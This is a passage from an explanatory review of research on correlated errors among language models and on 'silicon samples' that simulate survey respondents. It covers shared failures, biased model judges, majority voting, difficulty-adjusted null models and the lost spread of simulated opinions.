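| Error consistency | 0 | 0.375 |
| CAPA | 0 | 0.31 |
| Observed to expected shared failure | 1 | 2.5 |

### An early test of shared components

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues used their ratio to test the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems built from the same training data or the same underlying model will fail the same people more often. In their main experiments, they trained separate models on census or German credit records to make different predictions about each person, such as whether someone had a job and whether they had health insurance. They compared models that all learned from the same sample of people with models that each learned from a different sample from the same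 source.

Sharing a sample generally made the models fail the same people more often, although it barely changed their accuracy. There were exceptions, partly because all the models failed the same person so rarely that the counts were unstable. In the census data, the ratio was higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed near 1, so an audit that compared only groups would have missed most of the pattern.

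Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. In one experiment, models had to predict whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Models trained from scratch shared more failures than models adapted from CLIP, a general image model, although the hypothesis predicted the opposite. Bommasani and colleagues suspected that the models trained from scratch had all learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much larger training set protected the adapted models from doing so.

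As predicted, the models in the text experiments shared the most failures when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of it. But adjusting 0.08 percent of the foundation model's parameters led to about as many shared failures as adjusting all of them, so the number of shared parameters is a poor predictor of how much failures overlap. The experiments used small models doing different tasks and did not test whether large language models built by different companies make the same mistakes on the same task.

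### Hundreds of models and their wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. For the third, they had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions.

| Dataset | Models | Items per model | Agreement when both are wrong | Chance level |
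|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 0.42 | 0.127 |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 0.60 | 0.333 |
| Résumés | 20 | 1,800 | (ratings, so not applicable) | |

The chance level is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models on that leaderboard agreed more often than chance when both were wrong, as did 97.5 percent of pairs on HELM. Some of the closest pairs were obvious relatives, such as two versions of Meta's Llama, but others were not. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22 percent of the HELM questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of them. A customer who wanted independent opinions would have gained almost nothing by consulting both. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

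For the résumés, Kim and colleagues compared the models with their own hand ratings of 450 pairings. The residuals of two average-accuracy models from different companies correlated at about 0.65. This figure probably overstates how similar the models' errors are, because any error in the human rating enters both models' residuals. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models' and all the errors were independent, the residuals would still correlate at 0.5.

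Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs of models shared the most errors. On Hugging Face, using the same base architecture raised agreement by about 8 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by about 7. More accurate models also agreed more, even with these characteristics held constant. On HELM, when two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. The figure was about 74 percent if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. The corresponding increase on Hugging Face was only about 5 points.

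Goel and colleagues, using CAPA, also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The pattern held on both benchmarks they examined. CAPA's sensitivity to confidence is unlikely to explain it, since Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with other measures, and Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern using only the models' chosen answers.

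Training models to follow instructions seems to be part of the reason. The rise was steeper among instruction-tuned models than among base models, which have not had this training. In one comparison of models of similar size and accuracy, the CAPA between a Falcon model and a Llama model was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the instruction-tuned versions. Goel and colleagues suggest this may be because developers use similar instruction data. An instruction-tuned Falcon model that used the Mamba architecture, instead of the transformer architecture behind most language models, resembled the Llama model less, with a CAPA of 0.07. This comparison is too small to show how much variety a change of architecture would bring.

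More accurate models may also make more similar mistakes because they no longer make the easy ones, and their remaining mistakes are concentrated on questions with a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Suppose the key to a 100-question test is wrong on 10 questions. Two perfect models would both be marked wrong on those 10 and would give the same answer to every question, for a CAPA of 1. Kim and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others and may attract more accurate models.

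### Applicants whom every model rejects

To see how shared errors could affect job applicants, Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms hiring for the same job. Each firm used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. When 20 firms each used a different model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. That share would have been 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked applicants at random and 75 percent if they had all used the same model.

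A fifth is far more than chance would produce, but it doesn't measure error, because some of the rejected applicants were surely a poor fit. Twenty perfect judges of the same job would all deny interviews to the same 75 percent of applicants. The figure also comes from a simulation with 20 models and a few dozen résumés, whereas *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 3 million real applicants to employers that used commercial screening systems.

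Another simulation added the competition that Peng and Garg's theory describes, limiting each firm to one hire. Among markets where firms used language models, the best-rated applicants were least likely to find a job when every firm used the same model. They were most likely to find one when firms used the latest models from five companies. Those models shared more errors than models chosen at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. In line with the theory, applicants who found jobs when every firm used the same model were hired by firms they liked better. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job in that case, but multiplied it by about seven when firms ranked applicants at random.

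In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) found less exclusion in a broader test. They ran 50 language models, including open models of many sizes and leading commercial ones, on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. They compared the worry that similar models will exclude the same people everywhere with an opposing one, known as model multiplicity. This second worry is that equally accurate models will disagree so much that a person's outcome depends on which model judges them.

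The results fell between the two. Models resembled one another, but people were rarely excluded with no recourse, and changing the prompt produced some variety even within a single model. These findings are compatible with those from the simulated job market. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, each firm rejected three quarters of applicants, which makes rejection by every firm much more likely than when most people receive a favorable decision. The simulated firms also rated every résumé with the same instructions, whereas real employers might write their own.

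### Models as judges and teachers

Companies and researchers increasingly use one language model to mark another's answers. Shared errors distort the marks, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking will count the wrong answer as correct. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a weaker model answers 50 of those 80 correctly and no others. If the two models give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 20 questions they both get wrong, a judge that compares the weaker model's answers with its own will credit it with 62 correct answers instead of 50.

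On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that language models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge cannot mark an answer as correct when it gets the question wrong itself.

Using a judge from another company does not remove bias, because judges appear to favor models similar to themselves as well as models from their own family. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 others on free-text answers without an answer key. A large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had the lower score on the multiple-choice version of the test, 41 percent against 51 percent. Across all the judges, models more similar to the judge received higher marks, with correlations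 between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The evidence is correlational because the researchers could not vary similarity experimentally.

Differences between models are also useful when one is trained on another's answers. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones that had already been trained for the task. Averaged over 15 tasks and 12 pairs of models, the larger model's accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 percent, above the smaller model's 79.2 percent. It gained most on the tasks where the two had made the least similar mistakes. Much of that relationship reflected differences in accuracy between the two models, but a weaker correlation of −0.35 between similarity and gain remained after the researchers controlled for them.

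### Why fifteen models did worse than one

A popular way to use several models is to ask them all and take the majority's answer. If each model is usually right and their errors are independent, the majority will almost always be right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested majority voting in October 2026 with 15 models, without internet access, on 305 four-option questions that legal experts had checked. The models' accuracy ranged from 57.7 percent for Cohere's Command R to 90.5 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

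| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote | 84.3% |
| Best single model | 90.5% |
| Majority vote if errors were independent | about 98% |

The majority vote did better than 11 of the 15 models and worse than the other four, so it is still useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best. But a vote of 15 independent models with the same average accuracy would have done far better. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

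That 87 percent is not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60 percent, because Manrique and colleagues do not report the level expected by chance. If they counted the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two failing models that guessed at random would average 67 percent.

Two of their other conclusions are doubtful. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, which they take as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. But if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 percent of the time. They also found that the strongest models gave similar answers regardless of who had made the models. This comparison used raw agreement, so the strongest models would have agreed often simply by being right.

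The hardest questions suggest some sources of the shared errors. Some questions referred to a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and one concerned a 2024 court ruling that Manrique and colleagues believe was too recent for the models' training data. Models also tended to miss answers such as "both" or "none of the above." One answer option gave a contradictory figure, "thirty percent (10%)." A model could fail on any of these without having learned a peculiar habit in training. If many models fail because a question is hard or faulty, their shared errors may reflect the test more than the models.

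### How question difficulty looks like shared error

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) criticize the earlier studies, one of which Garg coauthored. They object that the measures Kim and Goel used allow for how accurate models are but treat all questions as interchangeable. If some questions are easy and others hard, two models will tend to succeed and fail together even if nothing else connects them.

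Suppose two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Each has a 95 percent chance of being right on each of the 50 easy questions and a 25 percent chance on each of the 50 hard ones, where the wrong answer looks more plausible. The models are independent, so on any given question, whether one is right doesn't change the other's chance of being right. Each model's overall accuracy is 60 percent.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions | Prediction from accuracy alone |
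|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.25% | 6.25% | 48.25% | 36% |
| Both wrong | 0.25% | 56.25% | 28.25% | 16% |
| Total agreement | 90.5% | 62.5% | 76.5% | 52% |

The models agree on 76.5 percent of questions, while their overall accuracy predicts only 52 percent. The excess comes entirely from mixing easy and hard questions, because within each group the models agree exactly as often as their accuracy on that group predicts. An analyst who knew only the overall accuracy would calculate an error consistency of 0.51 and could mistake it for strong evidence of monoculture.

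The example also shows that a majority vote can fail even when question difficulty is the only link between the models' errors. Fifteen such models would outvote the right answer on more than 98 percent of the hard questions. Overall, the majority would be right only about 51 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for any single model. Errors that come from difficulty harm the vote as much as any others, so someone deciding whether to poll several models should count them, although they need to be separated out when the question is whether different training would have prevented the errors.

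Jo and colleagues did so with item response theory, which test designers use to estimate the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students at the same time. In their version, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is:

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

The model's ability is θ, and the question's difficulty is d, which is lower for harder questions. The question's discrimination, a, is how sharply it separates able models from weaker ones. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, converts the sum into a probability. With a discrimination of 1, a model of ability 1 has a 93 percent chance of answering correctly when d = 0.5 and a 31 percent chance when d = −1.5. A model of ability −1 has a 31 percent chance and a less than 1 percent chance on the same questions.

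Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so the analyst chooses the values that best fit all the models' answers. A residual is the actual result, scored as 1 or 0, minus the predicted probability. If two models' residuals are positively correlated, the models succeed and fail together more than their abilities and the difficulty of the questions would predict.

Jo and colleagues applied this to HELM and to a version of the Hugging Face data with 451 models. When they treated every question as equally difficult, the correlations were slightly higher than under Kim's and Goel's methods. Letting difficulty vary between questions shrank the correlations substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

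Goel and colleagues had also checked the role of difficulty by dividing questions according to how many models got them right. Similarity was about the same at every level, except for a slight increase on the hardest questions, and they concluded that difficulty was not an important reason why similarity rises with accuracy. Jo and colleagues instead examined the overall amount of excess agreement. The two results need not conflict, because difficulty could account for much of that agreement without explaining why it rises with accuracy. However, Kohli's panel of nine judges provides some evidence against a large role for difficulty, since most of the panel's shortfall in effective votes remained after an adjustment for it.

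Jo and colleagues' measure of difficulty can also include mistakes that models share. Their main analysis treated every answer option as a separate item, which a model gets right by choosing a correct option or avoiding a wrong one. A wrong option that many models choose therefore counts as a difficult item, and the shared mistake disappears from the residuals. This is reasonable if the option would mislead any competent reader, but less so if it misleads language models in particular, perhaps because they all learned the same false claim from the web. The models' answers alone cannot distinguish these cases, although people's answers to the same questions could help. The correlations also shrank when Jo and colleagues treated each whole question as one item, so that result does not depend on treating the options separately.

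### When the null model explains too much

A null model can account for more than question difficulty. Some language models may be better at mathematics and others at law, so an analyst could give each one several abilities and let each question draw on a different mixture of them. Each refinement adds another possible explanation for agreement besides monoculture. Jo and colleagues proved that this process has no natural stopping point, because for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some null model makes the language models look independent.

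In the proof, every question has a hidden property that determines each model's chance of answering it correctly. That chance is 1 for every model that got the question right and 0 for every model that got it wrong. The null model then predicts every answer perfectly, leaving no residuals to correlate. Even two copies of the same model would count as independent, because the hidden properties of the questions would explain all their agreement.

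Nobody would propose that null model, but less extreme ones have a similar effect. When Jo and colleagues increased the number of abilities in steps from 1 to 64, the unexplained correlations on both leaderboards fell toward zero. Analysts can therefore find monoculture everywhere or nowhere, depending on how rich a null model they choose. The data can't determine how many abilities to include, because a null model may fit better by explaining away the correlation the analyst wants to measure.

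### When the models are too alike to compare

Estimates of difficulty also depend on which models took the test. Suppose an analyst tests only ten copies of one model. All ten will answer a question correctly or all ten will miss it, so the analyst will conclude that some questions are extremely easy and the rest extremely hard. Those estimates fully explain the agreement, leaving no sign that the ten are copies. Adding different models would reveal the copies if the new models succeeded on some of the "hard" questions and failed on some of the "easy" ones.

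Jo and colleagues showed this with models that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained 40 random forests, which combine many decision trees, along with 15 small neural networks and 2 logistic regressions. The random forests appeared almost uncorrelated when analyzed alone, even though they all learn in much the same way. Their correlations emerged as the researchers added the other kinds of model. OpenAI's models on HELM also looked independent when analyzed alone, but correlated once the researchers added models from other companies.

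The last step of the census experiment shows that the choice of models can also make the estimate of monoculture too high. Jo and colleagues added 25 artificial models whose chance of success was the same on every question. These models make the questions look more equal in difficulty than they are for real models, so some of the agreement that comes from real difficulty looks like monoculture.

The researchers also proved that the error in estimates of difficulty and ability has an upper limit proportional to 1/√h, where h measures how much the questions and models vary along the dimension where they vary least. If h is four times as large, the limit is half as high. The result of a monoculture test matters most when the available models are most alike, but the test is also least reliable then, because h is small.

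### Choosing and defending a baseline

Jo and colleagues recommend that researchers start by justifying their choice of models, questions and null models. The models should come from varied developers, and the questions should cover the skills in the benchmark's scope. Researchers should choose the null model based on a theory of which kinds of agreement to expect, not on which version fits best. They should then repeat the analysis with every reasonable null model and, if the results differ, look for the reason instead of simply reporting the preferred estimate.

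Jo and colleagues followed their own advice and fitted a null model with two abilities to each leaderboard. On HELM, the models fell along a single line that closely tracked overall accuracy. One ability therefore describes these models well, but Jo and colleagues leave open whether that means the models are independent or too alike for the test to detect what they share.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models formed two clusters that had little to do with accuracy. An analysis of accuracy by question type did not support the explanation that the clusters separated models good at different subjects, which would have made it reasonable to add a second ability to the null model. The clusters corresponded more closely to where the models came from, including their contributors and model families. Jo and colleagues therefore rejected the richer null model for this leaderboard and concluded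 that the leaderboard contains some monoculture.

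## Surveys comparing the opinions of models with those of people

To study opinions, researchers compare models' answers with the range of people's views instead of with an answer key. Some give models everyday requests and examine the values expressed in the replies. Others tell a model to answer as each of many different people, then check whether the resulting set of answers, called a silicon sample, resembles answers from real people.

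### Twenty-one models and 15,000 people

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, by a team mostly at Meta, compares 21 models with 15,000 people. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India) to match the national population on characteristics such as age, gender and education. The researchers collected 60 everyday chatbot prompts, including a request for story ideas and a question about who the Normans were. For each prompt they prepared three replies, two leaning toward opposite ends of a value dimension and one balanced between them.

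Most of the prompts concerned the two main dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. One dimension runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational values, which emphasize reason and social change. For example, a traditional reply to someone who is grieving might draw on faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time. The other dimension runs from survival values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression values, meaning individual autonomy.

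Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and picked a favorite from four replies to each, the three prepared ones and one that a Llama model had written without special instructions. The researchers scored a secular-rational or self-expression choice as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice as 0. They left out choices of the Llama reply and averaged the rest to give each person a score on each dimension. In every country, the scores centered on the balanced middle and spread widely to both sides. People differed much more within countries than between them.

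The models replied to the same prompts. GPT-4o judged each reply against the balanced one that participants had seen, and the researchers converted its verdict to a score of 1, 0.5 or 0. They averaged each model's scores across the prompts and repeated the process 20 times at a temperature of 1. In English, the models were almost exclusively on the secular-rational and self-expression sides.

### What the 41 percent means

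The models' English scores matched only 41 percent of people's scores. The researchers calculated this by taking the models' lowest score on each of the two dimensions and counting the people who scored at or above both minimums. If the minimums were 0.45 and 0.5, a person who scored 0.6 and 0.7 would count as matched, but a person who scored 0.3 and 0.9 would not.

This rule can overstate how well the models match people. A person who scores 1 on both dimensions counts as matched even if no model comes near that, and one unusual run out of 420 can lower a minimum so that more people count as matched. The rule can also understate the match, because leaving out choices of the Llama reply removes the cases in which participants liked what a model writes by default. The figure also doesn't measure how many people would be content with a model's answers, since someone with traditional leanings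 may still prefer a secular reply to many requests.

Some of the spread in people's scores is noise. If the prompts were divided evenly, each participant judged about seven per dimension. The score of someone who picked among the three prepared replies at random would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so even a population of such people would look fairly varied. The models' scores average about three times as many prompts, so they are less noisy. But noise cannot explain why the models lean one way, because it scatters scores to both sides of the middle.

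The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted toward traditional and survival values. The 41 percent figure therefore describes the models' behavior in English, and someone using the same model in Hindi may get a different mix of values.

The judge's accuracy is also in doubt. It agreed with the researchers' labels on 80 to 91 percent of the prepared replies, depending on the language and dimension, but those replies were meant to be clear examples, and ordinary replies are probably harder to classify. Random mistakes would pull the models' scores toward the middle, so they can't have produced the lean, but a tendency to classify neutral text as secular could have. The best check would be to have people in each country rate the models' replies.

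The researchers acknowledge that two dimensions cannot cover all human values. They chose broad ones because models whose replies miss such basic differences between people can't be representing everyone. The result is weaker evidence that the models are all alike, because they may differ on matters these dimensions leave out.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's replies more random, from 0 to 0.5 or 1 did not steadily increase the variety of values expressed. When the researchers drew four separate replies to each prompt at a temperature of 1, only 15 percent of the sets included a traditional reply and 30 percent included one that expressed survival values. Asking for four differing replies at once raised both figures.

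Earlier studies gave models multiple-choice questions from existing surveys. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with those of Americans on 1,498 Pew Research Center questions, as Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) recount in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*. Santurkar's team found that models' opinions were closest to those of younger and more liberal people. Esin Durmus and colleagues extended the comparison to dozens of countries with the GlobalOpinionQA dataset. The Meta team used open-ended replies because later work had shown that the values a model expresses in a multiple-choice survey often differ from those in its ordinary writing.

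### Simulated respondents

Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon samples in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They took real participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of voters, and wrote a short first-person description of each one's race, gender, age, ideology and party. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, then did what the survey had asked that person to do, such as choosing a presidential candidate or listing words to describe a political group. In the most demanding test, they gave GPT-3 eleven of a person's answers and asked it for a twelfth.

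Argyle and colleagues claimed that a model given suitable descriptions reproduces the patterns that link people's backgrounds, attitudes and choices, which they called algorithmic fidelity. They proposed using such models as surrogates for human respondents. Li, Li and Qiu (2025) point out in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* that the evidence consisted of statistics for fairly broad groups, such as the members of one party. A simulation can match these statistics while misrepresenting the people within each group.

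The method spread quickly. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) counted 75 preprints from 2023 to mid-2026 that made substantial use of it.

### Averages that hide lost spread

Suppose people answer a question on a five-point scale, and 20 percent choose each option. One simulation answers 3 every time. Another answers 2 half the time and 4 the other half. All three sets of answers have the same average, but they differ on other measures.

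| | People | Always 3 | Half 2, half 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |
| Entropy (bits) | 2.32 | 0 | 1 |
| Wasserstein distance from people | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from people | 0 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

The standard deviation is the typical distance of an answer from the average. It makes sense only when the options have an order. Entropy also works for options without one, such as brands or parties. If a share pᵢ of respondents choose option i, then:

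entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and highest when every option is equally popular. A 50–50 split on a yes-or-no question has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 95–5 split has 0.29 bits.

Two samples can have the same entropy even when their answers fall on different options, so researchers also measure the distance between answer distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the average number of scale points that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two, and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. It ignores the order of the options.

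Lam and colleagues found that the answers of GPT-5.4, a model released in March 2026, varied much less than people's. They gave the model 14 characteristics of each of the 2,012 people in the World Values Survey's Singapore sample, including age, religion, occupation and the language spoken at home. The model then answered 27 questions as each person, repeating each question 30 times. Eight questions were about the effects of immigration, and 19 asked how justifiable various acts are, from theft to divorce.

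The simulated averages differed from the human averages by about 0.4 human standard deviations, which Lam and colleagues consider moderately accurate. But the simulated answers varied less than people's on every question, and their standard deviation was only about 24 percent of the human one. Putting all the questions in one prompt, instead of asking a few at a time, gave a similar figure of 23 percent.

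On euthanasia, the model's average on the ten-point scale was 4.10 when it answered everything in one prompt, compared with 4.06 for people. Checking only the average would have made the simulation look nearly perfect, but the model's standard deviation was 1.05, compared with 3.17 for people.

On seven of the ethical questions, including those about theft, bribery and terrorism, the simulated answers were "never justifiable" essentially every time. Some of the variation in people's answers to such questions may come from misreading the scale or answering carelessly, which a simulation of opinions need not reproduce. Such errors are a much less plausible explanation for the variation in people's answers on the death penalty, which had a standard deviation of 2.99, compared with 0.64 for the model's.

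On the question about homosexuality, the simulated answers kept 70 percent of the human standard deviation, far more than on any other ethical question. Lam and colleagues suggest that the model recognizes homosexuality as a current moral controversy in Singapore. But the simulated average was 5.05 and the real one 3.38, a larger error than on most of the other ethical questions. A realistic spread doesn't guarantee a realistic average, so researchers have to check both.

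### "Correct answers" to questions that have none

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, tried to repeat 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that had rerun well-known psychology experiments with people. The participants were repeated runs of an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family. Six of the studies could not be analyzed because the model gave the same answer every time or almost every time, even to nuanced questions about politics, economics and morality. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect. Three of the other eight studies reproduced the original result.

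In one follow-up, changing the demographic details in the prompt did not remove the uniformity. Changing the order of the options sometimes changed which answer was "correct". In a survey of moral attitudes, the model identified as conservative in 99.6 percent of runs, and as liberal in 99.3 percent when the options appeared in reverse order. Its moral views leaned to the right in both cases. A researcher who used only one order would have found near-unanimous political identification without seeing that it depended on the order of the options.

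That model is old now, but Li and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in GPT-4 and three Llama models. They divided ANES respondents into 395 subgroups by sex, race, education and religion, and asked each model to answer questions about abortion and unauthorized immigrants as a member of each subgroup. They used the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options, so the results did not depend on temperature or random sampling.

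The variation ratio measures variety as the share of answers other than the most common one, so a ratio below 5 percent means that nearly everyone in a subgroup gave the same answer. On abortion, the ratio was that low in 40 percent of the real subgroups and in 80 percent of those simulated by GPT-4 and the largest Llama model. On immigration, it was that low in 30 percent of the real subgroups and in nearly all of those simulated by GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models.

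The real gap is probably wider, because the human figures overstate how much people agree. Fewer than 6,500 respondents were spread over the 395 subgroups, and any subgroup with only one member counts as unanimous.

### Why accuracy rewards the majority view

Li and colleagues offer an explanation for the lost minority opinions. Let pᵢ be the share of a group that holds opinion i and qᵢ the probability that a model gives that opinion. The chance that the model's answer matches that of a randomly chosen member is:

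Σ pᵢqᵢ

The expected match rate is a weighted average of the pᵢ, the shares of people who hold each opinion, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The model reaches that maximum by always giving the most common opinion. If 60 percent of a group say yes, a simulation that answers yes 60 percent of the time matches 52 percent of answers (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always answers yes matches 60 percent.

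On abortion, a perfectly faithful simulation would have matched 44 percent of respondents, after weighting the subgroups by size. GPT-4 matched 49 percent, and always giving each subgroup's most common answer would have matched 56 percent. GPT-4 scored higher than the faithful simulation would have because its answers varied less. Studies that report only how often simulated answers match real ones can therefore give higher scores to models whose answers vary too little.

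It is less clear whether this explains how the models came to behave this way. Li and colleagues assume that training rewards a model for matching as many answers as possible. But in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, the penalty is lowest if the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies. If 60 percent of answers are yes, a model that says yes 60 percent of the time would do better than one that always says it. Li and colleagues' argument fits preference training better, because that stage does reward the majority's favorite.

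Li and colleagues also found that the answers of simulated subgroups did not combine to give the answers of the whole group, as they must in a real survey. When the description gave only a person's sex, GPT-4's most likely answer was that women should always be able to obtain an abortion. When the descriptions also gave race, education and religion, the dominant answer was that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. The result of a silicon sample can therefore depend on how much detail the researcher includes.

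Biased training data is a common explanation for such failures. Julien Boelaert and colleagues tested it in *Machine Bias* (2025). As Li and colleagues summarize the work, the models' errors were unpredictable and did not mainly reflect the outlook of particular social groups. They also report that the simulated subpopulations differed from one another much less than real ones do. If that is right, researchers cannot repair a silicon sample just by giving more weight to groups underrepresented in the training data.

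### Individuals who are too consistent

A simulation can match both the average and the spread on every question and still misrepresent individuals. Suppose a country has two parties of equal size. On each of several yes-or-no questions, 60 percent of the first party and 40 percent of the second say yes, and within each party, a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answers to the others. In the simulation, every member of the first party says yes to every question and every member of the second says no.

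| | People | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Share answering yes | 50% | 50% |
| Standard deviation (yes = 1, no = 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of variance explained by party | 4% | 100% |
| Correlation between a person's answers to two questions | 0.04 | 1 |

The third row is the variance of the group averages divided by the variance of all the answers (eta-squared). In the last row, a correlation of 0.04 means that knowing one answer barely helps to predict another, whereas in the simulation any one answer is enough to predict all the rest. An analyst who compared the samples question by question would see no difference between them.

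Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found distortions of this kind in two Claude and two Llama models. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, people's political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variance in their confidence in banks, compared with up to about 67 percent in the simulated answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10 percent for people and 60 to 69 percent for the models. The larger models exaggerated these links at least as much as the smallest.

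Such exaggeration could mislead anyone deciding which group to target. When Chen and colleagues used the simulated answers to find the group that held an attitude most strongly, they picked the wrong group in at least half of cases.

The models also added little information about individuals. Chen and colleagues built a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographic characteristics. On the American questions, the table was right 58.9 percent of the time, and no model did better. On questions from the World Values Survey, it was right 38.8 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 25 percent for the models when they gave a single answer.

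These results are hard to reconcile with *Machine Bias*, which found too little variation between groups. Part of the conflict could come from how variation was measured, because groups can explain a larger share of the variance even as the differences between them shrink, if variation within groups shrinks even more. But Chen and colleagues also found that the gaps between groups were themselves two to four times too wide. The choice of questions and models may explain the rest of the conflict.

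In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) had three models simulate real respondents to three American surveys, given each respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The models' answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance as it did among people. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that most citizens form opinions issue by issue and that only the politically engaged are consistently ideological, but almost all the simulated respondents were consistently ideological.

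The newest of the three models, GPT-6.1-Sol, was the most extreme on every statistic. Bang and colleagues tested it on only one survey, and it answered all of a person's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent. But Lam and colleagues found that asking all the questions at once had no consistent effect.

Simulated opinions aren't always more consistent than people's. In the Singapore data, they were related to one another slightly more strongly than people's on ethical questions, but less strongly on immigration. American politics, where party is the main dividing line, may be where models are most likely to infer all of a person's opinions from one label.

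### Why added randomness does not help

Raising the temperature, telling the model to avoid stereotypes, and giving it a richer backstory all weaken excessive correlations. Bang and colleagues showed that these methods work largely by making each simulated person answer more randomly. In one survey, people answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, and 8.1 percent of their answers switched from one side of the scale to the other. With these methods, the simulated people of an open-weight Qwen model switched sides in 15 to 18 percent of cases. A researcher who surveyed them twice would mistake this added randomness for changes of opinion.

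When Bang and colleagues adjusted the same simulated people to answer as reliably as real ones, the excessive correlations returned. They concluded that the variety must come from lasting differences between people and that researchers should test simulated respondents twice.

Kumagae and Kaneko compared whole respondents instead of pairs of questions. They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and measured the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, to reflect the people whom the simulation represents badly, and divided it by the 95th percentile of distances between real people. A ratio of 1 means the simulation covers the population about as well as another human sample would.

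| Method | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Same models, adjusted to match people's answers to each question | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Each answer drawn separately from people's answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Answers drawn with people's correlations between questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The very crude method in the third row assembles each artificial respondent from unrelated answers, so a devout believer might also never pray. It still covered the real population better than any of the six models did. Adjusting the models' answers to match people's answers on every question improved the ratios, but they remained worse than those of the statistical method in the last row, which uses no language model.

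The comparison favors the statistical methods, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the answers of the same people the methods then had to cover. A researcher who already had those answers would not need a simulation. Still, the result shows that matching the answers to every question does not produce realistic people. The models failed in different ways. On the World Values Survey, Llama's simulated people clustered around typical respondents and left unusual ones uncovered. On the ANES, some of Qwen's simulated people combined answers in ways that resembled no real respondent. More reasoning, a fuller record of a simulated person's earlier answers or a stronger model sometimes lowered the ratio to the crude method's level, but never to the better method's.

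### Where newer simulations come close

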